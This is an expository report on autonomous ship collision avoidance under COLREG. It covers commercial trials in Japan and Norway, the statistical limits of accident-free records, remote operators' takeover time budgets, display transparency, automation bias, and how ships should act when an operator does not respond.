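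4. It adds B's velocity back, to turn these forbidden relative movements into forbidden courses and speeds for A. At 12 knots, A cannot use any course from about 17 degrees to port to 19 degrees to starboard.
5. It removes the options that break COLREG or that the ship cannot perform, and chooses the best of the rest.

Without the COLREG check, software that chose the smallest turn would steer A 17 degrees to port and across B's path, ahead of B. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) sets out Rule 15, which requires A to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, to avoid crossing ahead. The software therefore has to turn A at least 19 degrees to starboard to pass behind B.

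In *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) apply the rule by keeping only the velocities on the permitted side of the obstacle. Their program then picks the velocity closest to the one the ship would otherwise have used. It repeats the calculation ten times a second, and in their simulations each calculation took less than 6 milliseconds.

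The smallest permitted change isn't always the best, though. In this crossing, that program would slow A to 10 knots and turn it 11.5 degrees. This is enough to clear B by a mile, but B's officer might not notice it. Rule 8 calls for changes large enough to be "readily apparent" and for avoiding a series of small ones. The 30-degree turn from the earlier example would be easier to see, so a designer might set a minimum turn even when a smaller one would be safe by calculation.

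The method is closely related to the collision alarm in a traffic centre. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, prove that the two agree for circular ships that keep a constant velocity and are not already too close, because a velocity is forbidden exactly when the closest point of approach lies in the future and within the safety distance. The alarm tests only the ship's present velocity, while the velocity obstacle also covers all the alternatives.

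The two methods differ when the data is uncertain. If B's speed could be anything from 9 to 12 knots, the ships could pass between 0 and 0.71 miles apart, after 17.5 to 20 minutes. Software that stores only these two ranges has to allow for a collision after 17.5 minutes, even though no speed in the range would cause one at that time. A velocity obstacle avoids this problem because it keeps each distance paired with its time.

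Allowing for errors also requires larger turns. If B's position could be wrong by a quarter of a mile, the software can enlarge the circle by that much, which raises the smallest safe turn to starboard from 19 to 23 degrees.

The software must first decide which COLREG rule applies, but the rules were written for human judgement. Rule 14 covers ships that meet "ahead or nearly ahead", without giving an angle. Patil and colleagues count a ship within 5 degrees of straight ahead as head-on, and mention studies that used 15. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a paper on checking rule compliance in real time, uses 10. If another ship appears 7 degrees to port, a program with a 10-degree limit will treat the meeting as head-on and turn to starboard, while one with a 5-degree limit will treat it as a crossing and hold its course. Rule 14 tells a ship in doubt to assume a head-on meeting, but a program with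 a fixed limit never applies that instruction because it classifies every meeting as one or the other.

### When two duties conflict

Suppose a third ship, C, is 0.8 miles east of A and 0.75 miles behind it, heading north at 16 knots. C is overtaking, so it has to keep clear, and A has to hold its course and speed. But A also has to give way to B. Lercher and colleagues use the same kind of conflict to show that COLREG sets duties for pairs of ships and doesn't rank those duties when they clash.

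The table gives the distances if B and C hold their course and speed and A can turn or slow down instantly.

| What A does | Closest distance to B | Closest distance to C | Difficulty under COLREG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard now | 1.6 miles | Collision after 8 minutes | Turns into the path of an overtaking ship |
| Slows to 8 knots now | 1.0 miles | 0.8 miles | Does not keep its speed for C |
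| Waits 12 minutes, then turns 50 degrees to starboard | 1.0 miles | 0.6 miles | Acts late for B |
| Turns 17 degrees to port now | 1.0 miles | 1.1 miles | Crosses ahead of B and does not keep its course for C |

The turn that solved the two-ship problem is now the most dangerous option. Slowing down looks best, and Rule 8 requires it when a ship needs to avoid a collision or gain time to assess the situation. But a very large ship may not be able to slow down soon enough.

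COLREG leaves the choice to the officer's seamanship. Rule 2 holds a ship responsible for neglecting precautions required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and allows departures from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Rule 8 requires action with due regard to "good seamanship". An experienced officer on A might notice that C also has B on its starboard side and will pass only 0.4 miles from it, which the table doesn't show. C will therefore probably turn to starboard soon. If A and C both turn 30 degrees now, they will stay more than a mile apart. The officer could call C to ask whether it plans to turn.

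Lercher and colleagues turn part of this judgement into an explicit ranking. Avoiding a collision comes first, and giving way and holding course rank below it, with no order between them. This rules out the first option in the table, but it doesn't determine whether A should slow down or wait, because each does better on one of the two unranked duties. The manufacturer may rank those two duties itself, and many existing programs put giving way first. Two autonomous ships from different suppliers could therefore act differently in the same encounter without either breaking the law.

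The software from Lercher and colleagues also lets ships exchange proposed manoeuvres and agree on a set in which no ship would benefit from changing its own manoeuvre alone. In seven simulated encounters with up to four ships, they could trace every rule breach either to a conflict with another duty or to a manoeuvre that was physically impossible. This makes the decisions much easier to check afterwards. But every ship had to take part and commit to a complete track before the encounter began, and most ships at sea today could do neither.

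Patil and colleagues also simulated a three-ship encounter, in which their ship stayed at least 597 metres from the other two. One ship came from ahead and the other from starboard, so the rules for both situations called for a turn to starboard. The test shows that the program can handle two ships at once, but the test did not include conflicting duties.

### Japan's trials and services

Japan has the largest group of autonomous ships in commercial service. The Nippon Foundation, a charity, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to deal with a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents. The programme's best-known early trial used the *Suzaku*, a 95-metre container ship, between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay from 26 February to 1 March 2022. Sea and Job, a maritime website, describes the trial as a series of voyages that made up a simulated 790-kilometre round trip.

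The autonomous system was in use for 97.4% of the outward journey and 99.7% of the return, according to The Nippon Foundation (2024). The trade publication Riviera gives 99% overall for the 40-hour round trip and reports 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the outward journey alone, which made this a demanding test in busy water. If each direction took about 20 hours, the system made an average of one manoeuvre every 11 minutes on the way out.

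On the same assumption, people had control for about half an hour on the way out and four minutes on the way back. These times don't show how much the ship depended on them. Half an hour could be one planned period of manual steering in a harbour, which would be no concern, or, more worryingly, thirty occasions when somebody had to step in for a minute.

The second stage moved from demonstrations to regular service with four ships. The table is based on *MEGURI2040 Second Stage Results Announced* (2026) by Weathernews, which took part in the programme.

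| Ship | Type and length | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Ferry for 500 passengers, 66 m | Shin-Okayama to Tonosho | 5 December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | New container ship, 134 m | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | 28 January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Ship for trucks and trailers, 173 m | Kushiro to Hitachi | 9 February 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship, 97 m | Autonomous between Kobe and Nagoya | 25 March 2026 |

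The ferry crosses a busy inland sea full of islands and reefs. The *Hokuren Maru No. 2* makes a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres through thick fog and many fishing boats, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

Two remote operations centres support the ships. The permanent one is at Nishinomiya, near Kobe, and the other is in a trailer about seven metres long that staff can tow away from a disaster or power cut. In March 2026 the programme demonstrated simultaneous support for several ships in commercial service.

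The programme describes the ships as "Level 4", a term borrowed from cars for systems that need no human intervention in certain areas or conditions. Satoru Kuwahara, the project director, is more cautious in an interview with NYK. He says the system can run the ship alone when conditions permit, but its designers did not intend it for hands-off operation all year round. The bridge is unmanned, he says, but personnel remain on the vessel, and people can step in when traffic is heavy, the risk of collision is much higher than usual or the system becomes less stable.

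The likely savings in crew are also smaller than the label "autonomous" suggests. A coastal cargo ship of the *Mikage*'s size normally has six watchkeepers, who work in pairs. Kuwahara suggests replacing one of each pair with the system, which would leave three people, each standing watch alone. The chief engineer could move to a centre ashore.

The Nippon Foundation's March 2026 announcement did not give the share of time under automation or the number of interventions for any of the four ships. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the navigation the software does, or whether it needs less help than it did in 2022. Regular service is still an advance on a week of trials, partly because the ships now sail without the developers aboard. Japan's transport ministry plans to analyse data from the ships as it prepares for full commercial use by around 2030.

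In July 2026, an unmanned Chinese vessel of about 100 tonnes completed a round trip of 4,206 kilometres between Zhoushan and Sanya, according to China Daily's *Unmanned vessel sets milestone* (2026). It was smaller than the *Suzaku* but travelled more than five times as far. However, distance is a poor measure of difficulty, because a ship can cross hundreds of kilometres of open sea without having to avoid anything.

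### Yara Birkeland and its shore centre

The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory at Herøya to the port of Brevik, which takes about an hour. About two years after the ship's christening, its owner, Yara, counted 175 voyages since the spring of 2022. Its first fully autonomous voyage took place in March 2023, under human supervision.

At the time of that count, the ship could leave the quay, cross to Brevik and dock by itself while a navigator watched. The crew still moored it by hand, and tests of the AI system for steering around other ships and obstacles had not yet begun. The 175 voyages are therefore good evidence that the ship can carry cargo on battery power and some evidence about automatic crossing and docking, but they do not count as tests of autonomous collision avoidance.

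Yara expected to be close to finishing the autonomy trial by early 2026, more than a year later than first planned. It blamed the delay on the time needed to make the technology robust and the lack of regulations. Kongsberg, which supplied the ship's technology, reports in *The first electric autonomous ship ever* that the crew had fallen from five to three and would fall to two when the technician moved ashore.

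That move has led to a different kind of trial, in which one operator supervises several ships remotely. In July 2025 the operating company Massterly received approval to supervise one ship from its remote operations centre, and in October it received approval for two ships per operator. In February 2026 a single technician began a trial with three ships, the *Yara Birkeland* and the cargo ships *Marit* and *Therese*. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, all three still had crews on the bridge, and the technician said that talking to them made the job work.

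In both countries, then, technical jobs are among the first to move ashore. An engineer who watches temperatures and alarms on three ships can often deal with the ships one after another, but a navigator may not be able to if two of them meet traffic in the same five minutes. The Norwegian trial supports having one engineer oversee several ships much more than it supports having one navigator do so.

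### Missed targets in the Orca AI trial

All these ships need to detect what is around them, and a trial by Lloyd's Register came closer than most to testing this ability separately. Lloyd's Register is a classification society, a private body that checks ships against technical standards. It put an assessor on a small container ship for a five-day voyage from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta. The ship carried a camera system from Orca AI, which also supplied technology for the *Suzaku*. The system provided decision support while the crew navigated.

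The assessors compared the Orca AI system's detections with radar, AIS and the crew's lookout. The system found small and nearby craft that the conventional equipment did not always show, including at night, according to MarineLink's *Lloyd’s Register Live Trials Orca AI's Navigation Technology Onboard Vessel* (2026). This is useful, but a navigator also needs to know what the system missed.

The assessment measured precision, the share of detections that were real objects, and recall, the share of real objects that the system detected. Neither MarineLink nor Ocean News' *Lloyd's Register Assesses AI Navigation Technology in Live Vessel Trial* gives a value for either measure, so the published accounts don't show how many targets the system missed.

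Even a published recall figure would probably be too high, because assessors can count a missed boat only if they have another way of knowing it was there. Suppose a ship passes 100 small boats and its cameras detect 90. If radar, AIS and the lookout find only four of the other ten, the assessors will calculate recall as 90 out of 94, or 96%, when it is really 90%. A trial could avoid this by sending out boats with recorded positions.

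Orca AI also points to more than 1,200 ships that use its product. That shows commercial success, and the ships could provide a great deal of data, but their number does not measure the product's detection rate.

### An empty bridge in open ocean

If detection and judgement are hardest in crowded water, autonomy could be used elsewhere. In June 2026 four organisations agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" on an ore carrier that can load about 325,000 tonnes. The crew would stay on the ship, and the bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions such as an open-ocean passage, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026).

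Polaris Shipping, which owns the ship, will use its operating records to define where automatic operation should end, taking into account how quickly people respond. Avikus, a Korean developer, will specify the navigation system, and its parent company, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, will work out the changes to the ship. ABS, an American classification society, will review the safety case. So far the project is an agreement to study a concept, and no ship has sailed with an unmanned bridge under it, though The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* calls it an early test of the technology.

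The idea is sensible because ships are further apart in mid-ocean, there is nothing to run aground on, and an officer called from a cabin would often have time to reach the bridge. Two ships that approach head-on at 13 knots each and detect each other at 12 miles have almost 28 minutes before they meet. But if a ship at that speed first detects a drifting wooden boat at one mile, it has less than five. Low traffic makes such encounters rarer but no easier to handle. The study therefore needs to measure how far away the system can detect the hardest-to-spot object it is likely to meet, as well as how many ships normally use the route.

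### What a clean record can prove

Most of these projects report voyages without an accident. Such a record is evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than it sounds.

Let p be the chance of an accident on each voyage. If the voyages are independent, the chance of n voyages without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

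(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 voyages without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is therefore about 3%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out a rate of 3%, which no shipping company would accept.

Suppose conventional ships on a route have one serious accident in 10,000 voyages. Showing with the same confidence that an autonomous ship is no worse would require about 30,000 voyages without a serious accident. The *Yara Birkeland*, which averages two and a half voyages a week, would need 230 years to complete them. If one serious accident happened in that time, the number of voyages needed would rise to about 47,000.

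Counting manoeuvres instead of voyages gives a larger sample, but it is still too small to rule out frequent failures. Even if all 107 of the *Suzaku*'s outward manoeuvres succeeded without help, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.8% per manoeuvre. At five manoeuvres an hour, that would mean a failure about every seven hours. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters with no collisions and no broken rules. For 20 encounters, the formula gives an upper bound of 15% on the failure rate.

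The calculation is also optimistic, because real voyages are rarely independent. A hundred trips on one route in fine weather do not show how the software performs in fog. If the developer changes the software after voyage 80, only the last 20 voyages have tested the new version.

A supervising crew makes the record even harder to interpret. Suppose the software alone would cause an accident on one voyage in 50, but the crew catch nine out of ten of its mistakes. The ship will then have an accident on one voyage in 500, and has an 82% chance of completing 100 voyages without any. That clean record reflects the software and the crew together, so if the owner then takes the crew off the bridge, the accident rate will rise tenfold, to one voyage in 50.

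Published reports of trials with a crew aboard should therefore describe every intervention in as much detail as a terminal would need to judge changes to its plans, including the reason for the intervention and a simulation of what would have happened without it.

### Simulation, formal testing and near misses

Developers reply that nobody should rely on voyages alone. Michael Kei, a vice president at ABS, argues in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that physical trials can't cover everything a ship may meet, and that simulators can reproduce rare events too dangerous to stage at sea. ABS has an interest because it is helping to develop such a simulator, but Kei is right about the numbers, since a computer can run 30,000 encounters in far less time than a ship.

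The formula then applies only to the simulator. A million simulated encounters without a collision put the failure rate at sea below about three in a million, provided that real ships, sensors and weather behave like the simulated ones. If the simulator gives the software the exact position of every boat, more runs won't reveal what happens when the cameras miss one. Each simulation by Patil and colleagues involved 10,000 calculations, but these were steps in a single encounter and so count as one test.

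Formal testing starts with a rule written precisely enough for a computer to check whether a ship has obeyed it. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) does this for giving way. If an encounter lasts longer than a set time, the ship must make the required change of course within a separate time limit and be clear of the velocity obstacle within twice that limit. A program can then search for situations in which the ship breaks the rule, which is a much better use of computing time than running random encounters.

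The test result depends on how the rule was formalised. The formula covers only two ships at a time, so a ship could pass every test and still steer into a ship overtaking it while giving way to another. Someone also has to choose the time limits, which COLREG leaves open. "Good seamanship" is harder to formalise because it largely concerns situations the other rules don't settle.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. If conventional ships on a route have a near miss on one voyage in 20, an autonomous ship with the same rate would have only a 0.6% chance of completing 100 voyages without one, so a clean record would be strong evidence that its rate is lower. It is less certain that the ship would also have fewer accidents, because software that always keeps a mile from the ships it detects will have very few near misses with those ships, even if it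 often fails to detect others.

The data can also omit some of the most important near misses. If the list of near misses is based on the ship's own sensors, a wooden boat they failed to detect can pass ten metres from the hull without being recorded. Checking for such cases requires a separate record, such as shore radar, an independent camera or a report from the people in the boat.

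## Taking over from automation when time is short

On most of the ships in these trials, someone on board or ashore is supposed to take over when the software gets into difficulty. How much this protects the ship depends on how long the takeover takes and what the ship does in the meantime.

### The stages of a takeover

A takeover has five stages. A person notices that something needs attention, works out what is happening, decides what to do, gives the order and waits for the ship to respond. Any stage can fail even if the others go well. An operator may silence an alarm without understanding it, or may understand the situation but order a turn that the ship can no longer complete in time.

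Researchers call this understanding "situation awareness" and usually divide it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and predicting what will happen next. An operator reaches the first level by seeing a radar echo, the second by knowing that the echo is a ferry that has to give way, and the third by expecting the ferry to turn within two minutes.

How much an operator must catch up on before taking over depends on their role. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish a backup operator, who follows the ship's data and judges whether to step in, from a passive one, who stays on standby until the system asks for help. The passive operator can do other work but may know almost nothing about the situation when the request comes. In the 100 studies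 they reviewed, unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

Conventional ships already have a version of the passive role, because a master resting in a cabin has to take over when the officer of the watch calls. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about such calls in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. The masters said that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. In their most stressful cases, they took 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available.

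That leaves five minutes to spare on average, but nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest time reported was ten. More experienced masters did not report shorter times. All these figures come from memory, and few people can time themselves accurately while hurrying to the bridge.

A master called to an unmanned bridge would have only the bridge's alarms and messages, with no handover from an officer. In the survey's most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the alarms and messages as effective.

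### A time budget for two ships

Two ships are meeting head-on at 14 knots each, so the gap between them closes at 28 knots. An alarm sounds when they are 3 nautical miles apart. They will collide in 3/28 of an hour, which is 6.4 minutes or 386 seconds.

The operator has much less time than that, because the ship has to be on its new course well before the two would meet. If one ship turns by an angle θ when the distance between them is D, and the other does nothing, they will pass at a distance of:

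D × sin(θ/2)

To pass half a mile apart after a 30-degree turn, the ships must still be 1.93 miles apart when the turn is complete. For a 60-degree turn, 1 mile is enough. Suppose the ship takes 60 seconds to make the smaller turn and 90 to make the larger one. (To keep the sums simple, the ship goes straight on for that time and then changes course at once.)

| | 30-degree turn | 60-degree turn |
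|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to collision | 386 seconds | 386 seconds |
| Time before collision when the turn must be complete | 248 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Time the ship takes to turn | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Time left for the operator and the data link | 78 seconds | 167 seconds |

A remote operator with nothing else to do might take 10 seconds to notice the alarm, 60 to understand the traffic and 20 to decide and give the order. If the data link adds 5 seconds for the picture to arrive and the order to reach the ship, the total is 95 seconds. That is 17 seconds too late for the 30-degree turn, after which the ships would now pass 0.46 miles apart. The 60-degree turn would still work, with the ships passing 0.78 miles apart.

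These stage times are assumptions, and the 60 seconds for understanding is the least certain. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on automated inland vessels suggesting that takeovers take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. A master who needs 2.9 minutes to come from a cabin would miss the deadline for both turns. One who needs five minutes would arrive with 86 seconds left, less time than the larger turn takes.

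Sounding the alarm earlier, at 6 miles, would give the operator another 6.4 minutes. But predictions over longer distances are less accurate, so there would be more false alarms. The ship's sensors also may not detect a small boat until it is much closer than 3 miles.

### When the operator is busy with another ship

If the same alarm reaches an operator who is already steering a second ship past a ferry, they first need two minutes to leave that ship in a safe position. They then need 90 seconds instead of 60 to understand the new situation, because they are still thinking about the old one. They give the order 245 seconds after the alarm. Even with a 60-degree turn, the ships pass only about 365 metres apart, not much more than the length of a large container ship.

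In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested takeovers under time pressure in a simulator. The 32 participants, who were either gamers or navigators, each watched one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then dealt with two critical events. In the first event, the software detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, participants had to detect the problem and take control themselves. Participants had a critical time window of 20 or 60 seconds, and some had a decision support system.

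Participants performed worse when they had three vessels, less time or no decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall, although both had useful skills. Watching for longer affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

The result for three vessels is the most useful to ship owners. The finding on boredom is the least useful, because half an hour is short compared with a normal watch. The five conditions, with two settings each, can be combined in 32 ways, and there were only 32 participants. The experiment therefore allows a comparison of one vessel with three across the whole group, but provides little evidence about the worst case of three vessels, 20 seconds and no support. Practice may also have helped participants with the second event, because the software's handover always came first.

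As of December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels under realistic conditions. The Norwegian trial that began in February 2026, with one technician for three ships, isn't such a demonstration because all three ships had crews on the bridge.

How often an operator will be busy when a second ship needs help can be estimated. If each ship needs attention for a share u of the time, and one operator has N ships, the chance that at least one of the others already needs attention is:

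1 − (1 − u)^(N − 1)

If each ship needs help ten times a day, for about seven minutes each time, u is about 5%. With three ships, roughly one request in ten will come while the operator is busy, and with six, more than one in five will. The true figures are probably higher, because the formula treats the ships as independent. Fog in a busy strait can affect several ships at once, and a fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet, as it did with Auckland's straddle carriers.

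Krogness (2026), in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, reports that the SEAMLESS research project plans to have a shore crew that normally sees only the most important information from each ship and gets a full display when one needs help. If several ships had problems at once, responsibility for them would pass to a second crew on call.

In the head-on example, if transferring the ship to a second crew takes 30 seconds and that crew then needs the usual 95 seconds, they can order the turn after 125 seconds instead of 245. But the second crew has to be free at that moment, so an owner who relies on this can't also expect all the savings from giving each crew more ships.

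### How much the software should explain

The free operator spends more than half of the 95 seconds understanding the situation, so this step is a natural place to save time. The software could show what it had detected and why it planned to turn, which researchers call transparency. The operator might then not have to work this out from scratch.

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, ran the most informative experiment on it. They asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. There were 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

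More transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. In complex traffic, it also cancelled out the usual loss of comprehension, the second level of situation awareness. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. The researchers therefore advise caution in using such displays when time is critical.

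A navigator can thus understand the system better and still act too late. Ten extra seconds of reading would hardly matter on an open-ocean passage with half an hour's warning, but they would take an eighth of the 78 seconds available for a 30-degree turn. Showing the planned track first and the reasoning only on request would avoid much of this delay.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, got a less favourable result with students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Their displays added labels, diagrams and simulations in layers. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, but the extra information did not improve awareness at every level. The researchers also saw a tendency toward passive decision-making, which would be a serious side effect for displays meant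 to help people decide when to step in.

An explanation can also be narrower, covering only why the system proposes one manoeuvre rather than another. Jose, Madsen and colleagues built a display for this, described in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026). Their planner gives each possible manoeuvre penalties for collision risk, breaches of COLREG, departures from the planned course and other factors, and proposes the one with the lowest total. The display compares the proposal with the original route and one alternative, such as a turn to port, and shows the factor on which the proposal has the largest advantage.

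With invented costs, the comparison might look like this:

| Cost | Proposed turn to starboard | Alternative turn to port |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 4 |
| COLREG | 0 | 5 |
| Departure from course | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 11 |

COLREG has the widest gap, so the display would show the relevant rule. It would not show that the turn to port stays closer to the planned course, because the method leaves out every criterion on which the alternative does better. This keeps the message short, but the supervisor sees the strongest reason for the proposal and none of the reasons against it.

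Four experienced officers tried the display in four simulated encounters. They generally found the explanations useful, especially the comparison with another manoeuvre, but their answers indicated that the extra information added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the track on the chart made the reason obvious. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

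This seems to conflict with the finding by van de Merwe and colleagues that transparency did not add to workload. Their result deserves more weight because it comes from a controlled experiment with 34 people, while Jose and colleagues collected opinions from four. But both studies suggest that reasoning takes time to read. The officers could also pause and rewind the video, so the test doesn't show how they would cope with a ship that kept moving.

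Operators who did have a moving boat to handle wanted less text. Christensen and colleagues ran five handovers on the water, each near a flag that warns of divers. The operators, who were dividing their attention between the camera and a separate map, asked for short phrases, for hazards and the recommended path to appear on the camera picture, and for a permanent sign of who was in control. Five runs of one scenario can't establish how much time these changes would save, but they suggest an easy improvement to the layout.

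### Stated trust and measured reliance

A good explanation is of little use to an operator who ignores it or would have followed the software anyway. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) shows both how surveys of trust can help a company identify such operators and the limits of those surveys.

Of the 166 people who opened the online survey between December 2025 and mid-April 2026, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or watch officers. Participants looked at still images of two traffic situations, one simple and one crowded, and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with the output of a "maritime assistant", a name the researchers chose partly to avoid putting people off. The assistant was not working software, and its advice was always correct.

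The respondents had moderate trust in the assistant. On a five-point scale, they typically disagreed with statements that it was suspicious or unreliable (median 2), but were neutral about statements that they could rely on it (median 3). Trust was almost the same in both situations, and neither age nor sea experience made a statistically significant difference. In their comments, some respondents expected the assistant to give young officers confidence, while others feared that those officers would never learn to judge traffic for themselves.

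They also tended to disagree that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant, again with a median of 2. Most of them had already given the expected answer, so they had little to change. The result doesn't show what they would have done if they had been wrong and the assistant right, or the other way round.

Reliance is how people act on advice, and measuring it requires giving them some wrong advice. Suppose two officers give the same answers in a trust survey. In a simulator, both follow 95% of the good recommendations, but one also follows 90% of the bad ones and the other only 20%. The officer who follows fewer bad recommendations is a much better supervisor, but the survey would not show this. The LEAS test in Germany recorded what operators thought of the system but not whether they relied on it correctly.

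### Automation bias and unwarranted rejection

The officer who follows 90% of the bad recommendations shows automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. It takes two forms. An operator may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, for example by not searching the camera picture for a wooden boat because no alarm has sounded. An operator may also follow the system's advice when it is wrong, for example by accepting a turn towards a boat they can see.

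The passive decision-making that Madsen and colleagues observed is maritime evidence of this kind, though a tendency towards passivity is not a count of errors. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) studied the second form more directly, using a simple simulated collision avoidance task with an aid that was highly reliable but sometimes wrong. To help people judge when to comply, they sometimes paired the aid's recommendation with a measure of confidence based on how difficult the case was. Judging by the title, this did not reliably solve the problem.

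More accurate software may make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors from this bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 500 good recommendations has learned that checking is a waste of time. This isn't a reason to give ships less accurate software, because people would then have more errors to catch.

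The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The task had nothing to do with ships, but a similar effect of effort is plausible at a control desk. If approving a manoeuvre takes one click and changing it takes six, operators will probably approve some that they would otherwise have changed.

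The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The maritime studies here contain less evidence of it than they seem to. In the test by Jose and colleagues, the officers declined four of 16 proposed manoeuvres. Three refusals came in an encounter with two oncoming ships, where the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREG rule. The software could not make a radio call, so the officers may have had a good reason to refuse.

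The Swedish traffic centre operator who dismissed a correct message while a ship was dragging its anchor comes closer to showing prejudice against machines, but that message was just badly timed. Alarm fatigue can also lead operators to dismiss correct messages. That isn't prejudice either, but the ship still loses time.

Before a company decides how to train its operators, it needs to know how often they accept the software's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) and how often they refuse it when it is right. Warning operators not to trust the software could reduce automation bias but increase unnecessary refusals.

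### What the ship does if nobody answers

Training can't remove every delay, so a designer must also decide what the ship does while it waits. The table applies the four common arrangements to the head-on meeting, with a 30-degree turn by the software and a 60-second veto period.

| Arrangement | If the operator is silent | If the operator is late |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on consent | The ship keeps its course and collides | The proposed turn may no longer be large enough |
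| Act unless vetoed | The ship turns after 60 seconds and passes 0.53 miles away | A veto interrupts a turn that has already begun |
| Act and inform | The ship turns at once and passes 0.66 miles away | The operator has to understand a manoeuvre in progress |
| Hand over on request | The outcome depends on the fallback state | The operator takes over with little room left |

Jose and colleagues used the consent arrangement. The supervisor could approve the proposed manoeuvre or take control of the vessel, but could not ask for a different manoeuvre. This protects against a wrong manoeuvre by the software but not against an absent supervisor. Late approval is also a problem. If the operator approves the 30-degree turn three minutes after the alarm, the ships will pass 0.29 miles apart instead of 0.66. The software therefore has to keep updating its proposal and tell the operator when it changes.

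With a veto, the software treats an operator's silence as agreement. But the operator may be silent because they agree, because they are busy with another ship or because the data link has failed, and the software can't always distinguish these cases. An "I have seen this" button would at least separate a failed link from an operator who agrees or is busy.

A system can also combine the two arrangements. The software requests consent to turn, and if the operator hasn't responded by the last moment at which the turn would still work, it turns anyway. In the example, it could wait 78 seconds. This gives the operator as much time as possible, but the software has to calculate the deadline correctly, which it can't do for a boat it hasn't detected.

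Having the software act and inform the operator gives the best result in the head-on meeting because it wastes no time, but it also gives the operator the least influence over the choice of manoeuvre. It suits encounters that the software handles well, such as two ships in open water, much better than crowded ones where an officer would want to call the other ships first.

A request to hand over is the hardest case, because the software issues it when it can't deal with the situation. If the software stops steering when it makes the request, nobody has control until the operator responds. A ship usually can't just stop either. The 305-metre ship in the earlier simulations takes about eight minutes to stop from 12 knots, which is longer than the whole time budget, and a stopped ship may still be in the other ship's path.

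Christensen and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a cautious manoeuvre to give the operator more time. When an alert sounds, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, uses the camera image to choose one of several short paths or hold the boat's position. The operator can override the model with a joystick at any time. The method is meant for hazards that ordinary collision avoidance doesn't recognise, such as a fire or a flag warning of divers.

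On 40 harbour scenes, people accepted the model's choice in 68% of cases, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always keeping to starboard. In ten simulated scenes with a fire, the boat had moved an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, whereas staying on course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. The gain was small partly because the boat was moving at only one knot. In the five trials on the water, where the researchers triggered the alerts by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to respond. That is acceptable for a slow boat in a harbour, but it would use up more than a third of the 78 seconds in the head-on example. Faster models kept most of the ability to recognise hazards.

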